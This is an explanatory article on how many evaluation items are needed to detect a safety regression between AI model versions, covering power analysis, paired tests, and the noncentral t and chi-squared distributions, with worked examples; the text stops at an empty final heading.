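# How many evaluation items are needed to detect a safety regression between model versions

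## What it means to detect a safety regression

A safety regression is a true rise in the rate or severity of an AI model's unsafe behaviour from an old version to a new one. Developers look for regressions with safety evaluations, which consist of items, each a single prompt or task. Both versions answer the items, and a grader (a person or another model) labels every answer safe or unsafe. A version's violation rate is the share of items it would answer unsafely in the whole population from which the evaluation's items are drawn. The evaluator uses the labels to judge whether the new version's violation rate is higher. The smallest rise the evaluator can detect depends heavily on the number of items. Medical researchers set the size of clinical trials with power analysis, and evaluators can use the same method to calculate how many items they need to detect a rise of a given size.

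Scores differ from run to run even when the model hasn't changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) imagines a study in which a model's misalignment rate rose from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training, and asks whether the increase is real. The increase could be real, because an update aimed at one task can alter behaviour on others. But a model's answers vary and graders make mistakes, so the increase could also be due to chance.

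OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better but did worse on hate content, a regression that OpenAI describes as "not statistically significant". This means that chance alone could plausibly produce a drop of that size. It does not show that Astra is as safe as Sol on hate content, because a test with too few items would often miss even a serious regression.

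### The true difference and the observed one

Take as a running example an old version that answers 2% of items unsafely and a new version that answers 3% unsafely. When both versions answer the same items, every item falls into one of four cells:

| | New version safe | New version unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 96.2% | 1.8% (newly unsafe) | 98.0% |
| Old version unsafe | 0.8% (newly safe) | 1.2% | 2.0% |
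| Total | 97.0% | 3.0% | 100% |

The true difference, Δ, is 3% minus 2%, or one percentage point. Items on which the two versions get different results are called flips. In this example, 1.8% of items flip in one direction and 0.8% in the other. Adding these gives the flip rate, 2.6%, and subtracting them gives Δ.

An evaluator can only estimate these percentages from counts. A set of 1,000 items gives, on average, 18 newly unsafe items and 8 newly safe ones, but one set might give 14 and 11, and another 23 and 6. The observed difference therefore varies by chance around the true difference. The typical size of this variation is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the observed difference over many fresh sets of items. With 1,000 items it is 0.51 percentage points, so about 95% of sets would show a rise between zero and two points, although the true rise is one point.

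### Where the items come from

Drawing "fresh sets" of items assumes a larger population to draw from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) states this assumption explicitly, treating an evaluation's questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) also treats items as independent draws from one distribution, while acknowledging that someone may have picked them by hand. The assumption is useful even though it isn't literally true, because users will send prompts other than the 1,000 in the file, and the evaluator wants to know how the new version will handle those.

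If only these exact items matter, though, a result of 30 unsafe answers against 20 needs no statistical test, provided that each version always gives the same answer to the same prompt and the grader is reliable. If answers vary between runs, the same items need to be run again to estimate how often each version fails them on average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation prediction noise, which is the only kind that matters for a fixed set of items, and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

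In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" on the fixed items and "generalized accuracy" on the wider population. The choice can affect the conclusion. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in *New Report*, its summary of that work, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator has to decide which one to measure before calculating how many items are needed. The calculations below concern the wider population.

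Choosing which population of conversations to measure is harder, because the same rise in the error rate can be modest in one population and large in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results for two. The first is a set of deliberately difficult conversations, built around cases that existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that error rates on it do not represent average traffic. For the second, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had the new model regenerate the final reply, and estimated that 99.9534% of its outputs would comply with the harassment policy. A rise of one percentage point would be modest on the difficult set, but on ordinary traffic it would raise the rate of harassment violations from about 0.05% to 1.05%, a more than twentyfold increase.

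Difficult sets can also bias comparisons between versions. In the Astra card, OpenAI notes that older models refuse less often on its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing), as one would expect, since attackers designed those prompts to break earlier models. Such a set lowers the old version's score, which can hide a regression in the new one.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that even a perfect score on a test places no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use, unless we assume some link between the test prompts and real use. Kaur found that prompts in two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled a sample of 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the sets represent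 real attacks. Adding items to a test makes its results more precise only for prompts like those already in it.

### The vocabulary of a test

A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis that nothing changed, so Δ is zero. The evaluator divides the observed difference by its standard error to get a test statistic, and reports a difference if the statistic lies beyond a cutoff chosen in advance. The significance level, α, is the probability of reporting a difference when there is none, and is set by convention at 5%.

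Kaplan checked the 5% false-alarm rate by having each of 40 model configurations answer the same questions twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. On questions about self-interest, the two scores still typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that a test at the 5% level would not rule out) excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

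Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference is real. It depends on the size, so the same test may have 98% power against a large regression and 15% against a small one. The conventional target is 80%, which means the test would miss a real regression of the chosen size one time in five.

A two-sided test looks for change in either direction and splits its 5% false-positive rate into 2.5% for rises and 2.5% for falls. A one-sided test looks only for a rise and uses the whole 5% for it, which lowers the cutoff from 1.960 to 1.645. Kübler and colleagues use one-sided tests to check whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it worse, because they are interested only in degradation. That choice is fair if the evaluator makes it before seeing the results, but making it afterwards doubles the rate of false regression alarms. The calculations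 below use a two-sided test at 5% and 80% power unless they state otherwise.

In safety work, the two errors have very different consequences. A false alarm delays a release while the developer looks for a fault that does not exist, whereas a miss exposes users to a more dangerous model. Kaur defines a loss ratio, the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay, and works through the case of a regulator who sets it at 100. The conventional error rates of 20% for misses and 2.5% for false regression alarms suit such a regulator badly. If half of all updates were harmless and half were regressions of exactly the size the test was designed to detect, misses would account for 800 times as much expected loss as false alarms. Kaplan reports results at 80% power so that readers can compare studies, but adds that a monitor more concerned about misses would choose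 higher power and use more items.

### Two curves and a cutoff

Picture a horizontal axis for the test statistic, with a bell curve standing over zero. The curve describes the results an evaluator would get, over many sets of items, if the update had changed nothing. Draw a vertical line at 1.960, so that 2.5% of the curve's area lies to the right of it. Now slide a copy of the curve to the right until its peak stands over Δ divided by the standard error. The copy describes the results when the regression is real, and power is the share of its area beyond the line. (A two-sided test has a matching line at −1.960, but almost none of the shifted curve reaches it.)

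The distance of the slide is the noncentrality. The exact shapes of the shifted curves, the noncentral t and noncentral chi-squared distributions, depart somewhat from a plain bell, but the picture stays the same. More items shrink the standard error and so push the copy further right, while the line stays put. For the running example:

| Items | Newly unsafe and newly safe, on average | Standard error, in points | Peak of the shifted curve | Power |
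|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 and 4 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 18 and 8 | 0.51 | 1.96 | 50% |
| 2,033 | 37 and 16 | 0.36 | 2.80 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 72 and 32 | 0.25 | 3.93 | 98% |

With 1,000 items, the peak of the distribution falls almost exactly on the detection threshold. The test therefore has about an even chance of detecting the regression, even though the new version is 50% more dangerous than the old one.

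### The simplest formula for the number of items

We can find the number of items directly by scoring each item +1 if it is newly unsafe, −1 if it is newly safe and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is the observed difference in the unsafe rate. In the running example, the squared scores average 0.026, the flip rate. Subtracting Δ² (0.01² = 0.0001) gives a per-item variance of 0.0259. The standard error of the average over n independent items is √(variance / n).

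The observed difference has to exceed 1.960 standard errors before the test reports a rise. For that to happen 80% of the time, the peak of the shifted curve must lie a further 0.842 standard errors beyond the line, because 80% of a bell curve's area lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its peak. So Δ must equal 1.960 + 0.842 standard errors, or about 2.8. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

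n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × variance / Δ² = 7.85 × variance / Δ²

The running example requires 7.85 × 0.0259 / 0.0001, or about 2,033 items. A one-sided test replaces 7.85 with 6.18 and requires about 1,600. The two-sided test requires about 2,720 items if its power is raised to 90%, and about 3,370 if it is raised to 95%.

Miller derives the same formula, with extra terms for repeated answers, and applies it to a three-point difference with a variance of 1/9. The result is 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. That is too few for the running example, where Δ is a third as large. The smaller Δ multiplies the requirement by nine, and the lower variance of rare failures divides it by only about four.

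Because the formula squares Δ, halving Δ quadruples n. Detecting a regression of half a percentage point takes about 8,150 items if the flip rate stays at 2.6%. Most existing safety test sets are far smaller. Kaur simulated how well eight of them could distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, treating the two versions' results as independent. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had 22.6% power, and the largest set, with 2,100 questions, had 59.3%. Those percentages are consistent with a one-sided test; a two-sided test would have roughly 15% and 47% power. For 80% power in a two-sided test, Kaur gives 4,670 prompts per version, and the formula gives the same number when the two versions' variances are added.

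The formula's sample size is the number of independent units, so it can fail when an evaluation has few of them, even if it has many prompts. Kaplan's 180 self-interest prompts are six paraphrases each of 30 questions, and Kaplan counts them as 30 units. A variance estimated from 30 units is itself uncertain, which raises the proper cutoff from 1.960 to 2.045.

When violations are rare, their counts do not follow an approximately normal distribution, so the cutoff of 1.960 does not give the intended error rates. For example, the harassment estimate in the GPT-5.4 card implies about one violation in every 2,150 outputs, so a test of 2,000 such items would find about one violation on average and often none.

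Finally, the evaluator has to guess the variance before the test. An evaluator who assumes half the true variance will run half the items required, which lowers power from 80% to about 51%. In the analysis afterwards, using too small a variance raises the false alarm rate above 5%, while using too large a variance makes the test miss more real regressions.

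## The noncentral t distribution and graded scores

The simple formula for the number of items treats the standard error as known, but the evaluator has to estimate it from the same items that supply the observed difference. The ordinary t distribution accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate when setting the cutoff, which is why the cutoff for 30 units was 2.045. The evaluator can account for it in the power calculation by using the noncentral t distribution, which describes the test statistic when the regression is real.

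The noncentral t distribution best fits graded scores, which rate how harmful each answer is instead of sorting answers into safe and unsafe. Both methods are in use. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reproduces one grader prompt for a verdict of safe or unsafe and another for a score from 1 to 5, to one decimal place. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues had a language model rate financial and health advice from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), taking into account the likelihood and severity of harm and the answer's safeguards. Subtracting such a rating from 8 gives a harm score from 1 to 7. Graded scores can reveal a regression that safe/unsafe labels miss, for instance when answers that were already unsafe become more dangerous.

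They also depend heavily on the information given to the grader. In the same study, identical answers averaged about 5 when the grader had no information about the user and about 3 when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The grading alone caused this gap, so an evaluator comparing two versions has to grade both with the same instructions and context.

### From paired differences to a noncentral t

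Suppose both versions answer the same n items, and the evaluator subtracts the old harm score from the new one on each item. Assume for now that these paired differences are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean Δ and standard deviation σ. Write d̄ for their observed average and s for their observed standard deviation. The paired t statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

The noncentral t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and noncentrality μ is, by definition, the distribution of

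T = (Z + μ) / √(V / ν)

Here Z is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. V is independent of Z and has a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of ν independent standard normal variables. Setting μ to zero gives the ordinary t distribution.

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the paired t statistic by σ/√n shows that it has this form. Since d̄ is normal with mean Δ and standard deviation σ/√n, the new numerator, d̄√n/σ, is normal with mean Δ√n/σ and standard deviation 1, so it equals Z + Δ√n/σ.

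The bottom becomes s/σ. For normal data, (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. (One degree is lost because the n deviations from the observed average must add up to zero, so the last follows from the others.) The bottom is therefore √(V/(n − 1)). The average and the standard deviation of a normal sample are also independent of each other, which supplies the last condition. So the paired t statistic follows a noncentral t distribution with

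μ = Δ√n / σ and ν = n − 1

This μ is the true difference divided by its true standard error, which is how far the second bell curve shifted to the right in the earlier picture.

If the versions answer separate sets of m items each, the evaluator uses the two-sample t statistic. Let τ be the standard deviation of the scores within each version. The standard error of the difference is then τ√(2/m), so μ = Δ√(m/2)/τ, and ν = 2m − 2 because the evaluator estimates two averages. This test assumes that both versions' scores are equally spread out. When they are not, the usual remedy is to estimate the two variances separately, but the simple power formula is then no longer exact, as Tang (2018) points out in *A noniterative sample size procedure for tests based on t distributions*.

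The ordinary t distribution goes back to William Sealy Gosset, who published as "Student". Witkovský (2013), in *A Note on Computing Extreme Tail Probabilities of the Noncentral t-Distribution*, credits the noncentral version to Ronald Fisher. In 1936, Neyman and Tokarska studied how often Student's test misses a real difference. Johnson and Welch published a paper on the noncentral distribution's applications in 1940, and Owen published a survey of them in 1968.

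### Why the curve is skewed

The denominator, U = s/σ, is the ratio of the estimated standard deviation to the true one, so T = Z/U + μ/U. The first term is an ordinary t variable, symmetric around zero. The second term produces the skew, because the same unreliable estimate also divides the true difference.

Take μ = 2.92. If the evaluator's estimate of σ happens to be 20% too low, μ/U is 3.65, which is 0.73 above 2.92. If the estimate is 20% too high, μ/U is 2.43, only 0.49 below. Errors of equal size push the statistic further up than down, so the right tail is longer. The average of T also exceeds μ. A reference sheet, *Noncentral t distribution*, gives the average as

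μ × √(ν/2) × Γ((ν − 1)/2) / Γ(ν/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The excess over μ is about 2% with 34 items and 25% with five.

Shifting an ordinary t curve to the right by μ gives the distribution of Z/U + μ rather than (Z + μ)/U, so it is only an approximation. With five items and μ = 3.76, the correct curve has a mean of 4.71 and the shifted curve has a mean of 3.76. The error in power is much smaller in this case, with the shifted curve giving 81% and the correct curve 80%. Any statistics package can compute the correct curve, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

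### Power and the search for n

Let t* be the two-sided 5% cutoff from the ordinary t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The power of the test is

power = P(T > t*) + P(T < −t*)

where T has the noncentral t distribution. The second term, for a reported fall, is close to zero for any regression worth designing a test around.

In the first term, T exceeds t* whenever Z + μ exceeds t*U. If U were fixed, the probability of this would be Φ(μ − t*U), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. Since U varies between sets of items, power is the average of Φ(μ − t*U) over the distribution of U.

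That average has no closed form, so software computes it numerically. Witkovský compared several packages and found them fast and accurate for typical inputs, though some fail far in the tails. For one extreme case (a cutoff of 5 with μ = 15 and 100 degrees of freedom), the probability of falling below the cutoff is about 2.6 × 10⁻²¹, but MATLAB's standard function returned 4.5 × 10⁻⁴³. Such errors don't affect an evaluator aiming for 80% power, because that calculation involves much larger probabilities.

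No formula gives the exact n needed for a target power, because a larger n raises μ and also raises ν, which lowers t*. The usual procedure starts with the n from the normal formula, looks up t* for that n, computes μ and the power, and repeats these steps, adding one item at a time, until the power reaches the target. *Guidelines for effective sample size determination* (2001) defines the required size as the smallest whole number that achieves the target power.

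A worked example needs a plausible σ. For answers judged against highly vulnerable users, Kempermann and colleagues report standard errors of 0.09 to 0.11 points. Their design paired 24 questions in each field with three user profiles apiece, or 72 combinations, which implies that the scores themselves had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 points. The calculation, however, requires the standard deviation of the paired differences. Miller gives the relation between the two:

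σ² = τ_old² + τ_new² − 2ρ × τ_old × τ_new

where τ_old and τ_new are the standard deviations of the two versions' scores and ρ is the correlation between them across items. With both standard deviations at 0.9 and ρ at 0.5, a value Miller uses for illustration, σ is also 0.9. Noise in the grader's scores is already part of that figure.

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a rise of 0.45 points in the average harm score, which is half of σ. The normal formula gives 7.85/0.5² = 31.4, so 32 items. The search then runs as follows:

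| Items | ν | Cutoff t* | μ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31 | 2.040 | 2.83 | 78.2% |
| 33 | 32 | 2.037 | 2.87 | 79.5% |
| 34 | 33 | 2.035 | 2.92 | 80.8% |

The test needs 34 items. For a smaller rise of 0.09 points, or a tenth of σ, the normal formula gives 785 items and the noncentral t gives 787.

Detecting a rise of half a standard deviation in the scores takes 64 items per version if each version gets separate items. That means grading 128 answers, compared with 68 for the 34 paired items. Pairing requires fewer answers because the two versions' scores on the same item are correlated, and this advantage disappears if those scores are unrelated.

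Applying the standard error formula for pass or fail results to graded harm scores can affect the item count more than all of these refinements. Miller notes that the report on the Llama 3 models used that formula even where scores took fractional values, which tends to make the error bars too wide. When a 1 to 7 harm scale is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an average score of 5 becomes 0.67. The formula then assumes a standard deviation of 0.47, when the true figure in this example is 0.15. An evaluator who planned with 0.47 would ask for about ten times as many items as needed.

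### Why the gap is always about two items

Both examples need two more items than the normal formula gives, which looks odd because one test is more than twenty times the size of the other.

The reason is that U adds noise. The test reports a rise when Z − t*U is greater than −μ. If the evaluator knew σ, U would always equal 1 and all the noise would come from Z, which has variance 1. Estimating σ gives U a variance of about 1/(2ν), which raises the total variance to about 1 + t*²/(2ν). The required μ grows in proportion to the square root of the total variance. Since n is proportional to μ², n must grow by the factor 1 + t*²/(2ν).

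Now t* is close to 1.960 and ν is close to n, so the factor is roughly 1 + 1.92/n. Multiplying n items by that factor adds 1.92 items, whatever n is. A small test pays a large percentage and a big test a tiny one, but the cost in items is the same. Guenther published this correction in 1981, and Tang extends it to a wider family of tests:

n ≈ 7.85 × σ² / Δ² + 1.92

This makes the search unnecessary for most purposes. In very small tests the formula gives slightly too few items, and Tang adds a further term, 1.92²/n, to correct this. In a two-sample test the same gap applies to the total, so each version needs about one more item. Tang's table for that test shows that the gap changes little with the size of the difference. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the exact total is 127.5 and the normal formula gives 125.6. For two standard deviations, the totals are 10.2 and 7.9. When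 one group's variance is four times the other's, the gap is closer to three.

The normal formula is good enough for an evaluation with hundreds of items. Using the noncentral t distribution instead would raise Miller's 969 questions to 971. *Simple Power and Sample Size Estimation for Non-Randomized Longitudinal Difference in Differences* treats the two distributions as almost identical above 30 degrees of freedom, which is fair at the usual significance level.

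The normal formula is less accurate at stricter significance levels. The correction of 1.92 is half the square of the normal cutoff, so it rises when the evaluator demands stronger evidence, as someone running many comparisons should. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models used as stand-ins for survey respondents, includes a power table for its paired t tests. With α at 5%, the table gives the smallest detectable shift as 0.280 standard deviations for 100 pairs and 0.342 for 67. Those are the normal formula's values; the noncentral t gives 0.283 and 0.347, a trivial difference. But the audit also compares 37 models with one another, which makes 666 comparisons, and correcting for that many tests lowers α to 0.000075. For 100 pairs, the table then lists a detectable shift of 0.480, while the noncentral t gives 0.500. Detecting a shift of 0.480 would take about 108 pairs,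 so the normal formula is about eight pairs short, compared with about two when α is 5%.

### When there are few independent units

The correction matters most when the evaluation has few independent units. An evaluator might have only ten long agent scenarios, or several hundred prompts that paraphrase a few dozen requests and so count as a few dozen units. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's judgments, collected 8,387 bias scores on only 63 items. For one comparison, it averaged the scores for each item and ran a paired t test on the 63 averages, so ν was 62.

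The table gives the noncentrality μ needed for 80% power at different numbers of units. The last column gives the actual power if an evaluator uses the normal formula, which sets μ = 2.80 for any number of units.

| Independent units | Cutoff t* | Required μ | Detectable shift, in standard deviations | Power if μ is only 2.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 1.960 | 2.80 | close to 0 | 80% |
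| 100 | 1.984 | 2.83 | 0.28 | 79% |
| 30 | 2.045 | 2.90 | 0.53 | 77% |
| 10 | 2.262 | 3.15 | 1.00 | 70% |
| 5 | 2.776 | 3.76 | 1.68 | 56% |

Kaplan's 30 self-interest questions fall in the third row, where using the normal formula leaves power about three percentage points below the target. With five units, an evaluator who planned for a one in five chance of missing the regression would miss it almost half the time.

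Most of the difficulty with few units does not come from the t distribution, though, as the fourth column shows. If σ for the units is 0.9 points on the harm scale, the smallest rise an evaluator can reliably detect is 0.9 points with ten units and 1.5 points with five. Even if the evaluator knew σ exactly, the smallest detectable rise with ten units would be about 0.8 points. Averaging several prompts within each unit can reduce σ, but only down to the level set by real differences between units.

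### When the differences are not normal

The derivation assumed that the differences are normally distributed, but differences between harm scores cannot be. On a 1 to 7 scale, they lie between −6 and 6, and many will be exactly zero. Normality gives s² a scaled chi-squared distribution and makes s independent of d̄, and neither property has to hold without it.

Non-normal differences usually do little harm in large samples, because the average of many differences is still approximately normal and s is close to σ. Tang cites an extensive literature in which t tests work well under mild or moderate departures from normality, and advises checking the answer by simulation when the data are clearly non-normal or the sample is small.

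How large a sample is large enough depends on the data. In a paper for the Fourth Berkeley Symposium, Hotelling criticized the "hazy tradition" that large samples cure every problem of this kind, and pointed out that the normal approximation is typically close only within part of a distribution's range. Tests place their cutoffs in the tails, so a strict significance level depends on the region where the approximation is weakest. As n grows, the power formula becomes accurate for any single distribution with a finite variance. But *On the T-test* (2020) proves that no single sample size is safe for all such distributions, even if their values are bounded and they have mean 0 and variance 1.

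The problem is clear with pass or fail labels, where every difference is −1, 0 or 1. In the running example, 97.4% of the differences are zero. Suppose the evaluator runs a t test on 30 items. There is about a 45% chance that no items flip, in which case d̄ and s are both zero and the statistic is undefined. If exactly one item flips, the statistic is 1 or −1, regardless of the number of items. The fewest flips that can pass the cutoff of 2.045 is four, all in the same direction, which gives 2.11.

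For this test, the noncentral t distribution predicts about 6% power. The true power is under 0.2%, because a set of 30 items hardly ever contains four newly unsafe answers. The overall false alarm rate is also far below 5%, since flips are so scarce. But among sets with four flips it is 12.5%, because all four would go the same way one time in eight if the update had changed nothing.

Whether the approximation works therefore depends on the number of flips, and the number of items matters only because it affects that count. The 2,033 items that the simple formula requires would contain about 53 flips, enough for the statistic to behave much as the theory predicts. But for any fixed number of items, the approximation fails again if the flip rate is low enough, which is a simple case of the theorem.

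Graded scores can hide a similar problem. An average rise of 0.09 points might mean that many answers became slightly worse. It might also mean that 1.5% of answers went from 1 (harmless) to 7 (most harmful) and the rest stayed the same. In the second case, the whole regression comes from a few items, and a set of 100 would contain one or two of them. Most people would also find the second case much more alarming. An evaluator who tests only the average harm score implicitly treats six one-point increases as being as bad as one six-point increase.

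Many researchers switch to a rank-based test when scores are not normally distributed. Kempermann and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and compares the ranks of the rises with those of the falls. This limits the influence of extreme values, which is sensible when they are mistakes, but in a safety evaluation they may be the regression itself. A jump of six points gets only a slightly higher rank than a jump of three, so if most items show ordinary small fluctuations, a few catastrophic answers will barely change the result.

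Simulation avoids relying on either approximation. The evaluator draws n differences at random, with replacement, from a pilot run in which nothing changed, adds the regression the test is meant to catch, and runs the planned test. After several thousand repetitions, the power is the share in which the test detects a rise. Adding 0.09 points to every difference raises the mean by the same amount as adding six points to 1.5% of them, but the power can be quite different, so the evaluator has to specify which kind of regression the test is for. Repeating the simulation without the added regression gives the test's false alarm rate.

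## The noncentral chi-squared distribution and tests over several kinds of harm

Safety evaluations usually report a violation rate for each kind of harm. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, compares ten domains, including self-harm, hate speech and malicious use. A t statistic measures one difference at a time. To test all ten at once, an evaluator can divide each difference by its standard error, square the results and add them. The noncentral chi-squared distribution describes that sum when at least one difference is real. In the simplest case, it describes the standard test for comparing two violation rates.

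### A sum of squares

Take k independent standard normal variables Z₁, …, Z_k and shift them by fixed amounts μ₁, …, μ_k. The noncentral chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom is the distribution of

X = (Z₁ + μ₁)² + … + (Z_k + μ_k)²

and its noncentrality is the sum of the squared means:

λ = μ₁² + … + μ_k²

Some books define λ as half that sum, so a value copied from a table may be half the one used here. When every mean is zero, X has the ordinary chi-squared distribution.

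The means affect the distribution of X only through the total λ. The k shifted variables can be treated as the coordinates of a random point, so that X is the point's squared distance from the origin. The point's distribution is spread equally in every direction around its centre, so the distribution of X depends on how far that centre is from the origin, not on its direction. A shift of 3 in one category therefore has the same effect on X as a shift of about 0.95 in each of ten categories.

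The mean of X is k + λ. Each of its k terms expands to (Z + μ)² = Z² + 2μZ + μ². The three parts have means 1, 0 and μ², and adding these over all k terms gives k + λ. The variance of X is 2k + 4λ.

Software often computes the distribution as a mixture of ordinary chi-squared distributions. If J is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λ/2, a draw from an ordinary chi-squared distribution with k + 2J degrees of freedom has exactly the distribution of X. With k = 1 and λ = 7.85, J is zero about 2% of the time, and the draw then has a 5% chance of exceeding the 5% cutoff of 3.84. J is four about 20% of the time, which gives nine degrees of freedom and a 92% chance. Averaged over all values of J, the chance of exceeding the cutoff is 80%.

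The power is 80% here, as in the two-sided normal test, because with one degree of freedom this test is the normal test with its statistic squared. X exceeds 3.84 exactly when Z + μ is above 1.960 or below −1.960. The required λ is the square of the required μ, 2.80² = 7.85, which is the constant in the simple formula for the number of items.

### Comparing two rates

Suppose each version answers its own set of n items. Pearson's chi-squared test, which dates from 1900, compares the counts with those that would arise on average if both versions had the same violation rate. For the running example with 1,000 items per version, the average counts are:

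| | Old version | New version | Either version, if the rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Safe | 980 | 970 | 975 |

To compute Pearson's statistic, we square the gap between each of the four counts and its equal-rates count, divide by the equal-rates count, and add the results. Here every gap is 5, so the sum is 25/25 + 25/25 + 25/975 + 25/975 = 2.05. The noncentrality λ is the value Pearson's statistic would have if the counts exactly equaled their averages, so λ is also 2.05.

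The general formula follows in the same way. Write p̄ for the average of the two rates. Every count lies nΔ/2 from its equal-rates value, which is np̄ for unsafe answers and n(1 − p̄) for safe ones. Adding the four terms gives

λ = nΔ² / (2p̄(1 − p̄))

In the running example p̄ is 2.5%, so λ = 0.0001n/0.04875, which reaches 7.85 at 3,827 items per version. With 1,000 items per version, λ is 2.05 and power is about 30%. Giving each version a separate set of items requires 7,654 graded answers, compared with 4,066 when both versions answer the same 2,033 items.

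Detecting a halving takes more items when the starting rate is lower. If a rate halves from p to p/2, λ is close to np/6, so 80% power requires roughly 47/p items per version. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires 4,674 items per version, four more than Kaur's figure, because the formula uses the variance at the average rate instead of adding the two versions' variances. Detecting a drop from 8% to 4% requires only 554. In Kaur's simulations, four of the eight test sets had adequate power to detect a halving from 8%.

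### Why three different tests share one distribution

Two other common tests are the likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better two separate rates fit the data than one shared rate does, and the Wald test, which divides the squared difference between the rates by an estimate of the difference's variance. At the average counts in the table above, the Pearson, likelihood-ratio and Wald statistics are 2.05, 2.06 and 2.05. The three statistics differ more when the difference between the rates is large and the sets are small. With 100 items per version and rates of 2% and 10%, they are 5.67, 6.16 and 5.84, in the same order.

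All three behave alike because, in large samples, each is nearly a sum of squared normal variables, with one square for each difference tested. Proving this for a real regression takes care, because if Δ stays fixed while n grows, λ also grows and the statistic diverges to infinity. *A Riemannian Generalization of Wilks' Lambda for Testing Differences Among Brain Connectomes* (2025) notes that its own test statistics grow in proportion to n at a fixed difference, so they have no limiting distribution.

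Theorists therefore assume a difference that shrinks as the sample grows, Δ = c/√n, which keeps λ constant. Cochran suggested this in *The χ² Test of Goodness of Fit* (1952). Mitra used it to derive the noncentral chi-squared limit in *On the limiting power function of the frequency chi-square test* (1958), and Meng and Chapman derived the limit independently in 1966.

Slud (2020) states in *STAT 770 Handout on Power for Tests in GLMs* that any quantity that goes to zero in large samples when nothing has changed also goes to zero under these shrinking differences. The gap between the score statistic (Pearson's statistic, for two rates) and the Wald statistic is such a quantity, so both have the same limit. *Adaptive testing method for ergodic diffusion processes based on high frequency data* (2020) proves that likelihood-ratio, Wald and score tests also share a noncentral chi-squared limit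 in a model of continuous random motion, which is very different from a table of counts.

The size of a regression does not depend on the number of test items, so the evaluator sets c to Δ√n using the actual n and Δ. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (2010) used the noncentral chi-squared to estimate how many people a test would need for 50% power in two real tables, and checked the answers by resampling the data. For eye colour against hair colour, a strong association, the approximation gave 37 people and resampling gave 32. For number of children against income, a much weaker one, the figures were 439 and 425. The approximation improves as the difference gets smaller, which helps evaluators looking for a rise of one point, provided that the counts are not small.

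Zhang (2024), in *On the asymptotic distributions of some test statistics for two-way contingency tables*, is more sceptical. In Zhang's simulations, the approximation was good for a four-by-four table with 200 observations but still poor for a six-by-six table with 5,000, probably because λ was so large. By the formula Zhang quotes, λ was about 32 in the four-by-four table and 1,296 in the six-by-six table, where any sensible test would detect the difference almost every time. An evaluator aiming for 80% power works with a λ of roughly 8 to 16. For the related goodness-of-fit test, the noncentral chi-squared is the better approximation at moderate power, and a normal distribution centred on the fixed difference (the kind Zhang recommends) is better at high power.

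Wellner (2008), in *Local Power Approximations*, compares two treatments of Pearson's test. The denominators of λ contain the null hypothesis's probabilities if the truth approaches a fixed null, and the true probabilities if the null approaches a fixed truth. With 1,000 items per version, λ in the running example is 2.05 by one method and 2.13 by the other. This 4% difference is smaller than the error in most guesses about p̄.

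### The price of degrees of freedom

For each of the ten categories of harm, the evaluator divides the observed difference by its standard error, which gives ten independent statistics z₁, …, z₁₀ with means μ₁, …, μ₁₀ and variance 1. To test all ten jointly, the evaluator adds up their squares and reports a difference if the sum exceeds the ordinary chi-squared cutoff with ten degrees of freedom.

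| Degrees of freedom | 5% cutoff | λ needed for 80% power | Items needed, relative to one degree of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 7.85 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 11.07 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 18.31 | 16.2 | 2.1 |

The required λ rises because every category adds noise, whether or not anything in it has changed. When nothing has changed in any of the ten categories, the sum averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and a real shift has to be detectable against that variation. The required λ rises more slowly than the number of categories, because the standard deviation of the noise grows with √k and, with many categories, so does λ. Testing ten categories requires about twice as many items as testing one.

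### Pool, combine or test separately

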